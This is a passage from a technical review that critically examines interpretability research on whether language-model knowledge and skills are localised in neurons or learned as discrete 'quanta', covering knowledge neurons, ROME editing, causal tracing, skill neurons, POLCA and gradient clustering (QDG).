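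The specificity may also depend on the model. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, applied the attribution method to the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons appeared on nearly every list, whether the answer was a city, a planet or a chemical symbol. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, whereas one would expect it to fall if those neurons stored the fact. Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust predictions that earlier parts of the network have made.

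Balogh's test isn't a full replication, because Dai and colleagues kept only about four neurons after comparing paraphrases and found almost no overlap between relations in BERT. The rise in probability is also puzzling, because the formula implies that switching off a single neuron with a positive score must lower the probability. Either the neurons interacted or the ranking included negative scores. Balogh studied one layer of a small model and leaves open whether his conclusion applies to BERT.

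### Facts, grammar and word patterns

A few neurons can influence an answer without containing knowledge of the fact. Niu and colleagues tested this by applying the same search to grammar. English requires "this horse" but "these horses", a rule that doesn't depend on facts about the world. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in such a word and looked for the neurons in BERT that affect the choice.

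One neuron was selected for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those". Another was selected for 93 per cent of the combinations with "this" and 75 per cent with "that". Suppressing the plural neuron also made "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not involved these words. By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammatical rules were about as localised as facts, and the neurons for both were in the same layers.

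But the neurons didn't follow the grammatical rule exactly. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often precedes a plural one. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together. Suppression changed the model's choice between the correct and the incorrect form in at most 5.2 per cent of cases, so most of the decision must depend on other parts of the network.

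They then examined ROME, a method published by Meng and colleagues in 2022 that edits facts by rewriting the weights of one feed-forward layer. It succeeds far more often than editing knowledge neurons. After Niu and colleagues used it to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But when a sentence started with "Ottawa", the model still completed it by calling that city the capital of Canada. In another test, they edited the model to answer that a lawyer, rather than a dentist, treats a toothache. When the prompt said "tooth pain" instead, the model still answered with a dentist.

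The failed edits don't quite establish Niu and colleagues' conclusion that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge, because a model might store a fact separately for each direction or wording. The edit would then have changed one copy and missed the others. But a neuron that holds only one copy holds less than the whole fact, so finding it would not locate all of the model's knowledge of Canada's capital.

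### Why a successful edit doesn't show where a fact is

Dai and colleagues relied partly on the common argument that if changing certain neurons changes the model's answer, those neurons must hold the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of reasoning on whole layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model released in 2021.

Researchers have used causal tracing, a method developed by Meng and colleagues, to locate facts in a model. They first add random noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model can no longer give the right answer. In one example, adding noise to "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copy the feed-forward output of a few neighbouring layers from an undisturbed run into the disturbed one. The more of the original probability this recovers, the more information about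 the fact those layers carry.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts and edited each one with ROME at nine layers. If an edit worked by overwriting the stored fact, it should have worked best where tracing found the most information. In most layers, the tracing result had almost no correlation with the edit's success, and in layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

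ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact accumulates over many layers, so an edit elsewhere can override it. A strong enough push towards "Rome" in one layer will produce "Rome" even if the network retrieved "Ottawa" in another. Causal tracing may still show correctly where the information is. They also didn't test individual neurons. But researchers who edit a suspected location should try the same edit in other places, since it may work there too.

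Wang and Veitch (2025) did that with attention heads in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They used the 2023 model Alpaca-7B and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. An earlier method picks the 16 of the model's 1,024 heads whose activations best distinguish true from false answers, then adds a fixed adjustment to their outputs to make the model more truthful. Applying the method's adjustments to random heads worked much worse, which seemed to confirm that the 16 heads were special.

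But the same activations had been used to choose the heads and to calculate the adjustments, which may have favoured those heads. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best possible adjustment for each set, random heads often did just as well as the selected ones. Both sets came close to the result of adjusting the heads' output weights in every layer. Of the 24 heads they tried individually, five also achieved this, and none of the five had been good at distinguishing true from false answers. An edit can therefore succeed in many places, including some with no obvious role in the behaviour beforehand.

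### Skill neurons

A skill neuron is a neuron whose activation predicts the correct label on a particular task. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wen and colleagues searched for them in RoBERTa, a 2019 model similar to BERT. Their seven tasks involved judging a text's sentiment or topic, or the logical relation between two sentences.

They first adapted the model to each task by prompt tuning. This method places several artificial tokens, instead of words, before the text and adjusts the numbers that represent them until the model fills a blank with the correct label. The model's own parameters don't change. Every position in RoBERTa can draw on the whole text, so a neuron's activation at an artificial token depends on the sentence that follows.

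For each neuron *n* and artificial token *p*, Wang and colleagues calculated the average activation over the training examples. They treated this baseline as a dividing line. An activation above it counts as a prediction of one label and an activation below it as a prediction of the other. The share of correct predictions on separate examples is the neuron's accuracy, Acc(*n*, *p*). A neuron that is almost always wrong is as informative as one that is almost always right, so its predictivity is

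$$\text{Pred}(n,p)=\max\{\text{Acc}(n,p),\;1-\text{Acc}(n,p)\}$$

Suppose a neuron is above its baseline on 90 of 100 positive reviews and on 6 of 100 negative ones. Its activation correctly classifies 184 of the 200 reviews, so its predictivity is 92 per cent. A neuron with the opposite behaviour would get the same score. Wang and colleagues repeated prompt tuning five times, took each neuron's score at its best token each time, and averaged the five scores. For tasks with more than two labels, they split the task into yes-or-no questions and combined the best neuron for each.

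The table shows the accuracy of the whole model after prompt tuning, that of the best neurons, and the results of some further tests.

| Task | Whole model | Best neurons | Best neurons, random prompts | Same, untrained network | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 91.8% | 91.6% | 78.1% | 52.8% | 89.3% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 91.6% | 92.0% | 76.7% | 58.0% | 87.6% |
| Tweet (sentiment) | 70.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% | 48.3% | 69.0% |
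| MNLI (logical relation) | 76.8% | 74.7% | 39.8% | 32.2% | 70.0% |
| QNLI (question and answer) | 85.7% | 86.0% | 69.5% | 54.3% | 81.0% |
| AG News (topic) | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.0% | 62.7% | 99.8% |
| DBpedia (topic) | 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 60.9% | 99.0% |

On most tasks, one or two neurons predict the label about as well as the whole model. Guessing would score 33 per cent on Tweet and MNLI and 50 per cent on the others.

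To test whether the model needs these neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise to their activations, starting with the most predictive. Accuracy fell much faster than when they disturbed neurons in random order. Noise in neurons selected for the other sentiment tasks also reduced accuracy on the Tweet task more than noise in random neurons did, and neurons generally mattered most for tasks of the same type as the one they were selected for. The neurons are therefore somewhat specialised for sentiment or topics in general, rather than for a single dataset.

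Since prompt tuning doesn't change the model's parameters, the neurons' weights must come from pretraining. However, the tuned prompt could have given the neurons a new role. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the tuned tokens with random ones. The best neurons still did much better than those in an untrained network on six of the seven tasks. There was no difference on Tweet, so that task provides no evidence that the neurons had their role before tuning. Tuning helped considerably on some tasks, such as SST-2, where it raised the score from 78.1 to 91.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues also adapted models with two other methods that keep the neurons' weights fixed. Adding noise to the same neurons harmed these models too, which is further evidence that the neurons were useful before prompt tuning.

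Wang and colleagues also used skill neurons to make the model smaller. In the top nine of its twelve layers, they kept the 2 per cent most predictive neurons active and fixed all others at their baseline activation. A constant activation needs no calculation, so they could remove the fixed neurons' weights and add their constant effect to the layer's output. This left 66.6 per cent of the model's parameters and made it about 1.4 times faster. After new prompt tuning, accuracy fell by up to 7 points, except on AG News, where it rose slightly. The pruned model still had all its attention heads and three complete feed-forward layers, so the neurons kept in the top nine layers did not perform the task alone. Comparing it with a model that keeps a random 2 per cent would show how much the choice of neurons mattered.

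### Predicting an answer and causing it

A neuron can predict a label without influencing the model's answer. Suppose the lower layers detect that a review is positive, and many neurons in the upper layers become active as a result. Each of them predicts the label almost perfectly, but switching one off has little effect because the others carry the same information. High predictivity therefore doesn't prove that a skill neuron is important, which is why the experiments with noise are essential.

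Balogh gives an example from the last layer of GPT-2 Small, where strong activation of one neuron reliably indicates that a group of about 20 neurons is active. Setting this neuron to zero changed the model's perplexity by less than 0.1 per cent.

Conversely, a neuron that is equally active on positive and negative reviews does not predict sentiment, but the model may fail without it. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports tests on 21 language models in which masking as few as three neurons caused a catastrophic loss of performance. Three models with about 70 billion parameters failed on all seven benchmarks after such masking. A researcher who tested only arithmetic might have wrongly concluded that these neurons were specific to arithmetic.

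Comparisons with random neurons don't rule out this mistake, since most neurons matter very little individually. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in most cases models performed almost normally after 15 per cent of their neurons were masked at random. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that nearly 10 per cent of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had to be removed before accuracy on four benchmarks reached zero. Removing almost any important neuron will therefore do more damage than removing a random one. To show that a neuron belongs to a particular skill, researchers also need to measure how much its removal damages other skills.

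### Hallucination neurons and relation neurons

Newer studies vary in how well they meet these standards. Some look only at activity. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the search for skill neurons to open-ended writing by correlating activations with outside labels or the model's own confidence. On arithmetic problems, this revealed previously unidentified shortcuts. *SelectInfer* (2026), a method for running language models on small devices, compares the 40 per cent most active neurons across tasks. These overlapped by 59 to 70 per cent between batches of prompts from the same task, but only by 24 to 26 per cent between tasks. If the second figure refers to pairs of tasks, it is about what chance would produce, because two random selections of 40 per cent have about a quarter of their combined neurons in common. These overlaps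 measure which neurons are active and do not establish which ones the model needs.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, did intervene. They re-examined a claim by Gao and colleagues that a very small set of neurons detects and controls hallucination, a model's tendency to make up false answers. Using Gemma 3 4B, a Google model from 2025, they generated ten answers to each question and kept only the questions the model answered correctly either every time or never. They then trained a classifier to separate these two groups using as few of the model's 348,160 neurons as possible. For general trivia questions, it used only nine. Given one question from each group, it ranked them correctly 81 per cent of the time.

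The evidence that the neurons predict errors is much stronger than the evidence that they cause them. Setting the nine neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent. Cavus and colleagues describe the effect as statistically significant, but they compared it with no intervention, not with zeroing random neurons, which produced a drop more than half as large. If the neurons caused false answers, switching them off should also have raised accuracy rather than lowered it. Accuracy may have fallen because the classifier could also select neurons whose activity indicates a correct answer.

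Other neurons could also have served as predictors. When the activations of two neurons rise and fall together, a classifier limited to a few neurons keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out. Repeating the selection on resampled data often produced a different list, and no neuron was on the list for all three sets. Cavus and colleagues measured the effect of the intervention by accuracy on the same kind of questions, so their results don't show whether it damaged other abilities.

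Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more complete test in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*. They looked for neurons specific to a relation, such as a company's chief executive or a person's father, rather than to an individual fact. In Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, they ranked 835,584 neurons by how well their activation distinguished prompts about one relation from prompts about others. They selected the top 3,000 for each of 12 relations, set their outputs to zero, and asked the model about 50 subjects not used in the selection.

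Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations, whereas setting 3,000 random neurons to zero had little effect on average over ten random selections. The comparison is not very strict, because the selected neurons were mostly in the middle layers, while Liu and colleagues drew the random ones from the whole model. Disabling the selected neurons also rarely reduced accuracy to zero, so even 3,000 neurons did not contain all of the model's information about a relation.

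Liu and colleagues also measured the damage to the other 11 relations. The father and mother relations shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and removing the father neurons made the model worse at naming mothers. Less obviously, removing the neurons for a star's constellation impaired answers about which continent a landmark is on. When Liu and colleagues removed more than 3,000 neurons, accuracy on the chosen relation kept falling while the average effect on the others levelled off, so the neurons were at least partly specific to their relation.

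The pattern of side effects differed in Llama-2-13B, even though both models had learned from the same data. A map of one model's neurons may therefore be of little use for another model in the same family. In the smaller model, removing the neurons for one relation sometimes improved performance on another. That model became better at naming people's mothers after Liu and colleagues switched off the neurons for any of five other relations, which would be hard to explain if each relation had its own store.

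## Are skills learned all at once?

Networks trained on multitask sparse parity learn each subtask abruptly, but that dataset consists of all-or-nothing problems. To test whether language models learn from ordinary text in the same way, Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. The models had from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. The results were much less clear-cut than those for parity.

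### Single tokens in the Pythia models

The derivation of the scaling law assumes that a model has the same high loss on all tokens whose quantum it lacks and the same low loss on all others, so its losses would form two clusters. In the Pythia models, losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but the remaining losses did not form a second cluster. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits.

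This rules out only the simplest version of the hypothesis. A model that can continue lists predicts the "B" after "(A)" with near certainty, but the first word of a new paragraph is hard for any model to predict. If the losses before and after learning differ from token to token, many discrete drops would also produce a spread-out distribution. A better test is to track the loss on each token separately across model sizes.

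In some of these single-token curves, the loss dropped at one model size and hardly changed otherwise. In most, it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret the abrupt curves as those of monogenic examples, which depend on one quantum, and the gradual curves as those of polygenic examples, which benefit from several quanta learned at different sizes. They regard these two types as the ends of a spectrum.

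But the interpretation assumes that quanta exist, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, and it can fit almost any curve. Suppose the loss on a token is 6.0, 5.5, 4.8, 4.0, 3.1, 2.5 and 2.2 bits in the seven models. Six quanta worth 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 bits would explain these numbers exactly, but so would a gradual process. Testing more model sizes wouldn't help, because one could assume more quanta. Only a rising curve would be hard to explain, since an additional quantum should never make a prediction worse, and even then a small rise could be due to random variation. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process may be the simpler explanation.

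The abrupt curves are also unreliable evidence. If random variation makes one token in 10,000 look suddenly learned, a search through 10 million tokens will find about 1,000 such tokens. Some researchers have therefore looked for separate steps inside smooth curves, and others have repeated the training to see whether the abrupt changes recur.

### Looking for steps inside smooth curves

Even if several quanta help with the same token, researchers might be able to tell them apart by which parameters change as the network learns each one. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra use this idea in a method called Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA). It splits a token's loss curve into several curves, one for each of several directions in which the parameters can move. A direction is a combination of parameter changes in fixed proportions,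 such as raising one weight by two units for every unit another is lowered.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first choose the directions. At regular intervals during training, they look for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to the earlier ones. Some of these directions only reflect the parameters swinging back and forth, so the researchers discard any along which training raised the average loss.

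Next, they calculate how much the movement along each direction changed the loss on each token. For token *x* and direction *b*, the change between checkpoints *t* and *t* + 1 is approximately

$$\Delta L_b(x,t)\approx\big(b\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and ∇*L* is the token's gradient. The first factor gives the rate at which the token's loss changes along the direction, and the second gives the distance that the parameters moved. If the loss falls by 2 bits per unit of movement and training moves the parameters by 0.05 units, the direction gets credit for an improvement of 0.1 bits. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a small correction for curvature. The running total of these changes is the token's projected loss for that direction.

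Finally, for each direction, they exclude the tokens whose projected loss rose and group the rest by the shape of their projected loss curves. A token can belong to different groups for different directions, so the method allows for polygenic tokens.

They first tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer depend on a carried 1. In 347 + 215 = 562, for example, the tens digit is 6 instead of 5 because 7 and 5 make 12. The table compares how well different methods found a group of digits that required carrying. It also gives the share of all groups that had a hidden breakthrough, which is Kangaslahti and colleagues' term for a breakthrough that comes after the ordinary loss levels off.

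| Curves used for grouping | Carries in the purest group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual parameters | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |

The comparison covered groups where most of the carries were to the tens or hundreds place. If the digits of the sums are random, about 47 per cent of the digits in these two places involve a carry, so the ordinary loss curves hardly did better than chance. POLCA had more chances to find a pure group, because it regrouped the tokens for each of up to 50 directions. But each group had to contain at least 150 tokens, and 97 per cent in a group that large is very unlikely to be luck. The model evidently learned carrying in a way that sets it apart from the rest of addition.

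The evidence that the model learned carrying suddenly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most. Even a very smooth curve has such a moment, so the last column of the table shows when groups changed fastest, not how abruptly. The result also depends heavily on the choice of directions, since random ones identified carrying almost as well but produced few hidden breakthroughs. The projected loss can also fall sharply along one direction while it rises along another, which leaves the model no better at predicting the token.

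Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied POLCA to a transformer with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. For 22 of the 26 directions they kept, they could describe at least one group simply by parts of speech. One such group was the places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, they found a group of appositions, such as "the capital of France" in "Paris, the capital of France", and a second group of similar phrases that were not appositions, such as items in a list. When the projected loss of one group fell, the other's rose. This looks more like a trade-off between competing behaviors than the addition of a new module, which should help on some tokens without affecting the others. On average, the projected loss along a direction rose on more than half of all the tokens.

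Kangaslahti and colleagues take a breakthrough as a sign that a model either knows a concept or does not, with little in between. Their results better support the more modest conclusion that related tokens often improve together at times when the average loss shows nothing unusual. This could also happen if the model learned each concept gradually.

### Training the same model many times

Researchers can test abrupt curves more directly by retraining a model with a different seed, the number that sets random choices such as the parameters' starting values. Most published scaling curves use one training run per model size, so one unlucky run can look like a threshold. In a January 2026 essay, Michaud examined tokens on which the loss in one series of runs dropped sharply above 160 million parameters. On many of these tokens, models of that size trained with other seeds had already made partial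 progress.

For those tokens, the sharp drop was at least partly due to chance in one training run. The partial progress is also hard to reconcile with the tokens being monogenic, because a model should then have either the high loss or the low one, with nothing in between. The tokens may instead depend on several quanta, some of which the other runs had learned.

Few public models have been trained enough times for a thorough test. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, bringing the total to ten runs at each of five model sizes. Ten runs can show that one run's result was a fluke, but they give only a rough idea of how results are distributed. If one run in ten learns a certain skill on average, there is a 35 per cent chance that no run in a set of ten learns it.

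Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained far more copies of smaller models. In one experiment, they trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed. Above a certain size, the models formed two clusters, one that failed and one that did well. As size increased further, the share of successful models grew gradually, and so did their average accuracy. Someone who trained only one model of each size could see either a sudden jump or steady improvement, depending on which cluster each model fell into.

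The models still formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so the clusters were not an artifact of scoring whole answers as right or wrong. Successful models first appeared quite suddenly, at three layers or two attention heads per layer. This suggests that the skill requires a minimum capacity, but many models well above the minimum still failed to learn it. In a similar experiment on counting, wider networks were less likely to succeed over part of the range of widths, although the successful ones kept improving.

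Training large language models hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues retrained parts of existing ones. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, with random values. They then trained it further on mixtures of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, repeating this 80 times for each mixture.

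| Share of MMLU questions in the training mixture | Accuracy of the 80 models |
|---|---|
| 5% | mostly near 0% |
| 10% | one cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| more than 20% | all around 25% or higher |

When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the training mixture, the models' losses on the test were also bimodal, and a statistical test confirmed this. A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the task every time from the same mixture. These clusters are little evidence of what the models knew. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent accuracy, so the clusters differed mainly in whether a model answered with one of the permitted letters. Most of the network was also kept from the original model, which could already answer such questions. The experiment shows that models can relearn an answer format in an all-or-nothing way, but it does not show that they learn everything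 this way.

A third experiment used a grammatical rule for forming questions. Turning "The dog that can bark will sleep" into a question requires moving "will", the main clause's auxiliary verb, rather than "can", the first auxiliary. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on questions that fitted both the correct rule and the rule of moving the first auxiliary, then tested them on sentences where only the correct rule worked. In one setting, most of the six-layer models got every sentence right and some got every sentence wrong. The three-layer models formed a single cluster at around 70 per cent accuracy because they applied neither rule consistently.

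These results give the quantization hypothesis mixed support. The larger models ended up in one of two states, as the hypothesis would suggest, but the smaller ones settled in between. The models that failed had learned a competing rule, whereas the hypothesis describes a network only by which quanta it has or lacks. The addition and grammar tests also measured how models generalise beyond their training data, while the quantization model is meant to explain the average loss on text similar to the training data.

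Zhao and colleagues found that the average loss on the training data had a distribution with a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds, and they conclude that the clustering is specific to emergent tasks. Quanta could also produce this distribution, so it is not evidence against them. If each run randomly acquired some of a thousand independent skills, the total loss would have a bell-shaped distribution across runs, even though each skill was either present or absent.

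### Progress that the loss doesn't show

Even when finished networks fall into two clusters, a network may move gradually from one state to the other during training. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) found this in sparse parity, the problem on which the quantization model's original experiments were based. The networks made no visible progress for a long time and then learned the task abruptly. But the average gradient was slightly different for the relevant bits than for the others, and training steadily amplified this difference. The networks were therefore making continual progress that didn't appear in the loss or the error rate, rather than finding the relevant bits by blind search.

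The solvable model of Nam and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose a skill's strength starts at 0.0001 and grows towards 1. By the time it reaches 0.01, it has grown a hundredfold, but the squared error has fallen by only 2 per cent. This first phase takes a third of the total time to reach a strength of 0.99. On a plot, the error would look almost flat during this phase, even though the strength would rise steadily on a logarithmic scale.

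Whether parity is a discrete skill therefore depends on the definition. The loss drops suddenly, and a network that has finished training should either solve the problem or guess. But even parity is not discrete if the term rules out partial progress inside the network. The quantization model requires only that finished networks do not settle at intermediate levels of a skill. This can be true even if the network progresses smoothly towards the skill during training, and a sudden drop in the loss is not enough to establish it.

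### A test with many seeds

To check this requirement, researchers would have to look at how the losses of many finished networks are distributed. Consider a token on which the loss is 6 bits without a certain skill and 1 bit with it. Imagine hundreds of training runs at each of three model sizes, with the following results:

| Model size | Average loss | If the skill is discrete | If the skill improves gradually |
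|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 bits | 80% of runs near 6 bits, 20% near 1 bit | nearly all runs near 5 bits |
| Medium | 3.5 bits | 50% near 6 bits, 50% near 1 bit | nearly all runs near 3.5 bits |
| Large | 1.5 bits | 10% near 6 bits, 90% near 1 bit | nearly all runs near 1.5 bits |

The average loss across runs can be the same whether a skill is learned all at once or gradually. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues suggested using several seeds to test whether the average loss on a token falls smoothly as models grow. That test isn't enough, because in the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the average changed fairly smoothly even though individual models clearly succeeded or failed. The distribution of losses across runs is what distinguishes the two cases. If the skill is discrete, the losses should form two clusters with an almost empty gap between them. As models grow, the clusters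 should stay in place while more runs land in the lower one. If the skill improves gradually, a single cluster should move from 6 bits to 1.

For this test, researchers would have to pick the tokens with one set of runs and test them with another, since some tokens would look abrupt in the first set by chance. They would also have to train each network until its loss on the token had settled, because the loss may pass briefly through intermediate values even if the skill is discrete. And they would have to check what the networks in the upper cluster do, because two clusters can also form when networks learn two rival rules, as in the experiment on questions.

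Two clear clusters on many tokens would be strong evidence for discrete skills, but a single sliding cluster would be weaker evidence against the original hypothesis, because its defenders could reply that the token is polygenic, meaning that it depends on several quanta. A token that depends on two quanta can have up to four different losses, and one that depends on ten can have up to 1,024. With a little random variation, that many levels would look like a single cluster. In his January 2026 essay, Michaud admits that no clean experiment could now falsify the original hypothesis, and he proposes a more cautious "weak quanta hypothesis".

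The derivation by Nam and colleagues also works for gradual learning, so researchers could explain how loss scales with training time without claiming that everything a network learns is discrete. To test discreteness itself, they would have to name particular tokens as monogenic, meaning that predicting them depends on a single skill, before starting training runs with new seeds. Even one cluster of those tokens whose loss fell gradually would then count against the claim.

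## Do clusters of gradients reveal the units a model uses?

Even if a network's skills are discrete units, its loss curves don't show what those units are. Michaud and colleagues therefore proposed Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), which groups examples by the similarity of the loss gradients they produce. The gradients for two predictions should hardly overlap unless the model uses the same module for both, in which case both gradients should point to changes in that module's parameters. QDG needs only the finished model, whereas POLCA and the search for units in checkpoints need copies of the network saved during training.

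### Sorting tokens by their gradients

Each example is a token together with the text before it. Michaud and colleagues kept only tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits), so it gave the correct token a probability above 90 per cent. They reasoned that a model may have no mechanism for a token it predicts badly, and that confident predictions are more likely to depend on a single quantum. They also dropped many tokens that the model could have copied from the context. If a text had already mentioned "New York City", they left out "City" after the next "New York". Such tokens are very common, and QDG had trouble grouping them in early tests.

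For each remaining token, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to all the parameters in the attention and feed-forward layers. They then divided this gradient *g* by its length, so that only its direction counts. Otherwise the most confident predictions would hardly register, because their gradients are very short. The angular similarity of tokens *i* and *j* is

$$s_{ij}=1-\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos(\hat g_i\cdot\hat g_j),\qquad \hat g_i=\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert}$$

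It is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite. Suppose a tiny model has four parameters, the first two in one module and the last two in another. Four tokens might then give these results:

| Token | Gradient | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Similarity to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
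| B | (4, 3, 0, 0) | 0.91 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| C | (0, 0, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| D | (3, 4, 3, 4) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1 |

The last step, spectral clustering, treats the tokens as points joined by links whose strengths are the similarities. It uses the whole table to position strongly linked tokens close together, then divides the tokens into the number of groups the researcher requested. With two groups, A and B would go in one and C in the other. D has to go in one of them, although it uses both modules and is as similar to C as it is to A. QDG thus treats each token as depending on one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic" because they believe most tokens are polygenic.

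Similar gradients are also an imperfect sign of a shared mechanism. For a single weight matrix and a single position in the text, the gradient combines two vectors: the matrix's input *x*, and a vector δ that describes how the loss would change with the matrix's output. The dot product of two such gradients is

$$g_1\cdot g_2=(x_1\cdot x_2)\,(\delta_1\cdot\delta_2)$$

If a model uses one mechanism to predict two different tokens, the δ vectors may differ so much that the gradients look unrelated. Two predictions of the same token are likely to have similar δ vectors near the output, even if the model computed them in different ways. QDG therefore probably favours groups of examples with the same correct token.

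### What the clusters contain

Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to 10,000 tokens from the Pile, using the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside the embeddings. The gradients for these tokens contain about 190 billion numbers, and the computing resources required kept them from trying a larger model. They requested 400 clusters, an average of 25 tokens each.

Many of the clusters had a recognisable theme. Most consisted of predictions of the same token, but Michaud and colleagues read through them and found that the examples usually had more in common. A few clusters followed a more abstract rule, such as one of numerical sequences, where the correct tokens were different numbers. Another cluster consisted of line breaks in text with a limited line length.

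They also tried QDG on TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple children's stories. One cluster contained the word "time" after "Once upon a", which is coherent but trivial, since a single memorised phrase explains it. Others contained commas after expressions such as "all of a sudden", or nouns that the story had already mentioned. These are closer to skills, because the model could apply the same patterns to new stories.

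The evidence that the clusters are coherent comes from people reading them, and people can easily find a theme in a small group of passages that all continue with the same word. Comparing the clusters with passages grouped only by their correct next token would show how much the gradients add. Even a coherent cluster is only a collection of examples, and Michaud and colleagues say that it doesn't explain the mechanism behind them.

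The choice of tokens also limits the results. QDG leaves out all the poorly predicted tokens, which account for most of the average loss. Its clusters cover only tokens that even the smallest model predicted with almost no loss.

### Testing the frequencies of the clusters

If each cluster corresponds to a quantum, its size should reflect how often the model uses that quantum. Michaud and colleagues used this to test the theory. Given the α of 0.083 they had measured on the Pythia models, the theory predicts that a model uses the quantum of rank *k* with a frequency proportional to $k^{-1.083}$. On a plot of cluster size against rank with logarithmic axes, this power law is a straight line with a slope of −1.08.

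Because they didn't know the right number of clusters, they repeated the clustering with many different numbers and measured the slope of the envelope, the outer edge of the resulting curves taken together. The slope was −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the prediction.

Michaud and colleagues estimated the uncertainty using simulated data. They generated random gradients for 1,000 artificial subtasks with known frequencies, added noise, and clustered the gradients. Steeper frequency distributions gave steeper envelopes, but with errors of around 0.2.

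The error was larger in a test with a trained network. The test used 10,000 examples of multitask sparse parity that the network had solved, with subtask frequencies that followed a slope of −1.4. QDG returned a slope of about −1.1. Someone who didn't know the true frequencies would have concluded that α was 0.1 instead of 0.4. With α at 0.1, the theory implies that halving the reducible loss takes about 1,000 times as many quanta, rather than about 6 times as many. The task was also much better suited to QDG than language is, because every example depended on exactly one subtask.

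QDG's slope for language was steeper than the predicted −1.08, even though the method made the slope for parity too shallow. If it had the same bias on language, the true slope would be about −1.54, even further from the prediction. Nobody knows whether the bias is the same, so the 0.2 may not be a reliable margin of error.

Even if the 0.2 margin of error is correct, the measurement barely constrains α. The slope is −(α + 1), so an error of 0.2 in the slope is also an error of 0.2 in α, more than twice the value the test was supposed to confirm. The table shows the values of α implied by the measured slope and by each end of its margin.

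| Slope | α | Increase in quanta that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.04 | 0.04 | 34 million-fold |
| −1.08 (predicted) | 0.083 | 4,200-fold |
| −1.24 (measured) | 0.24 | 18-fold |
| −1.44 | 0.44 | 5-fold |

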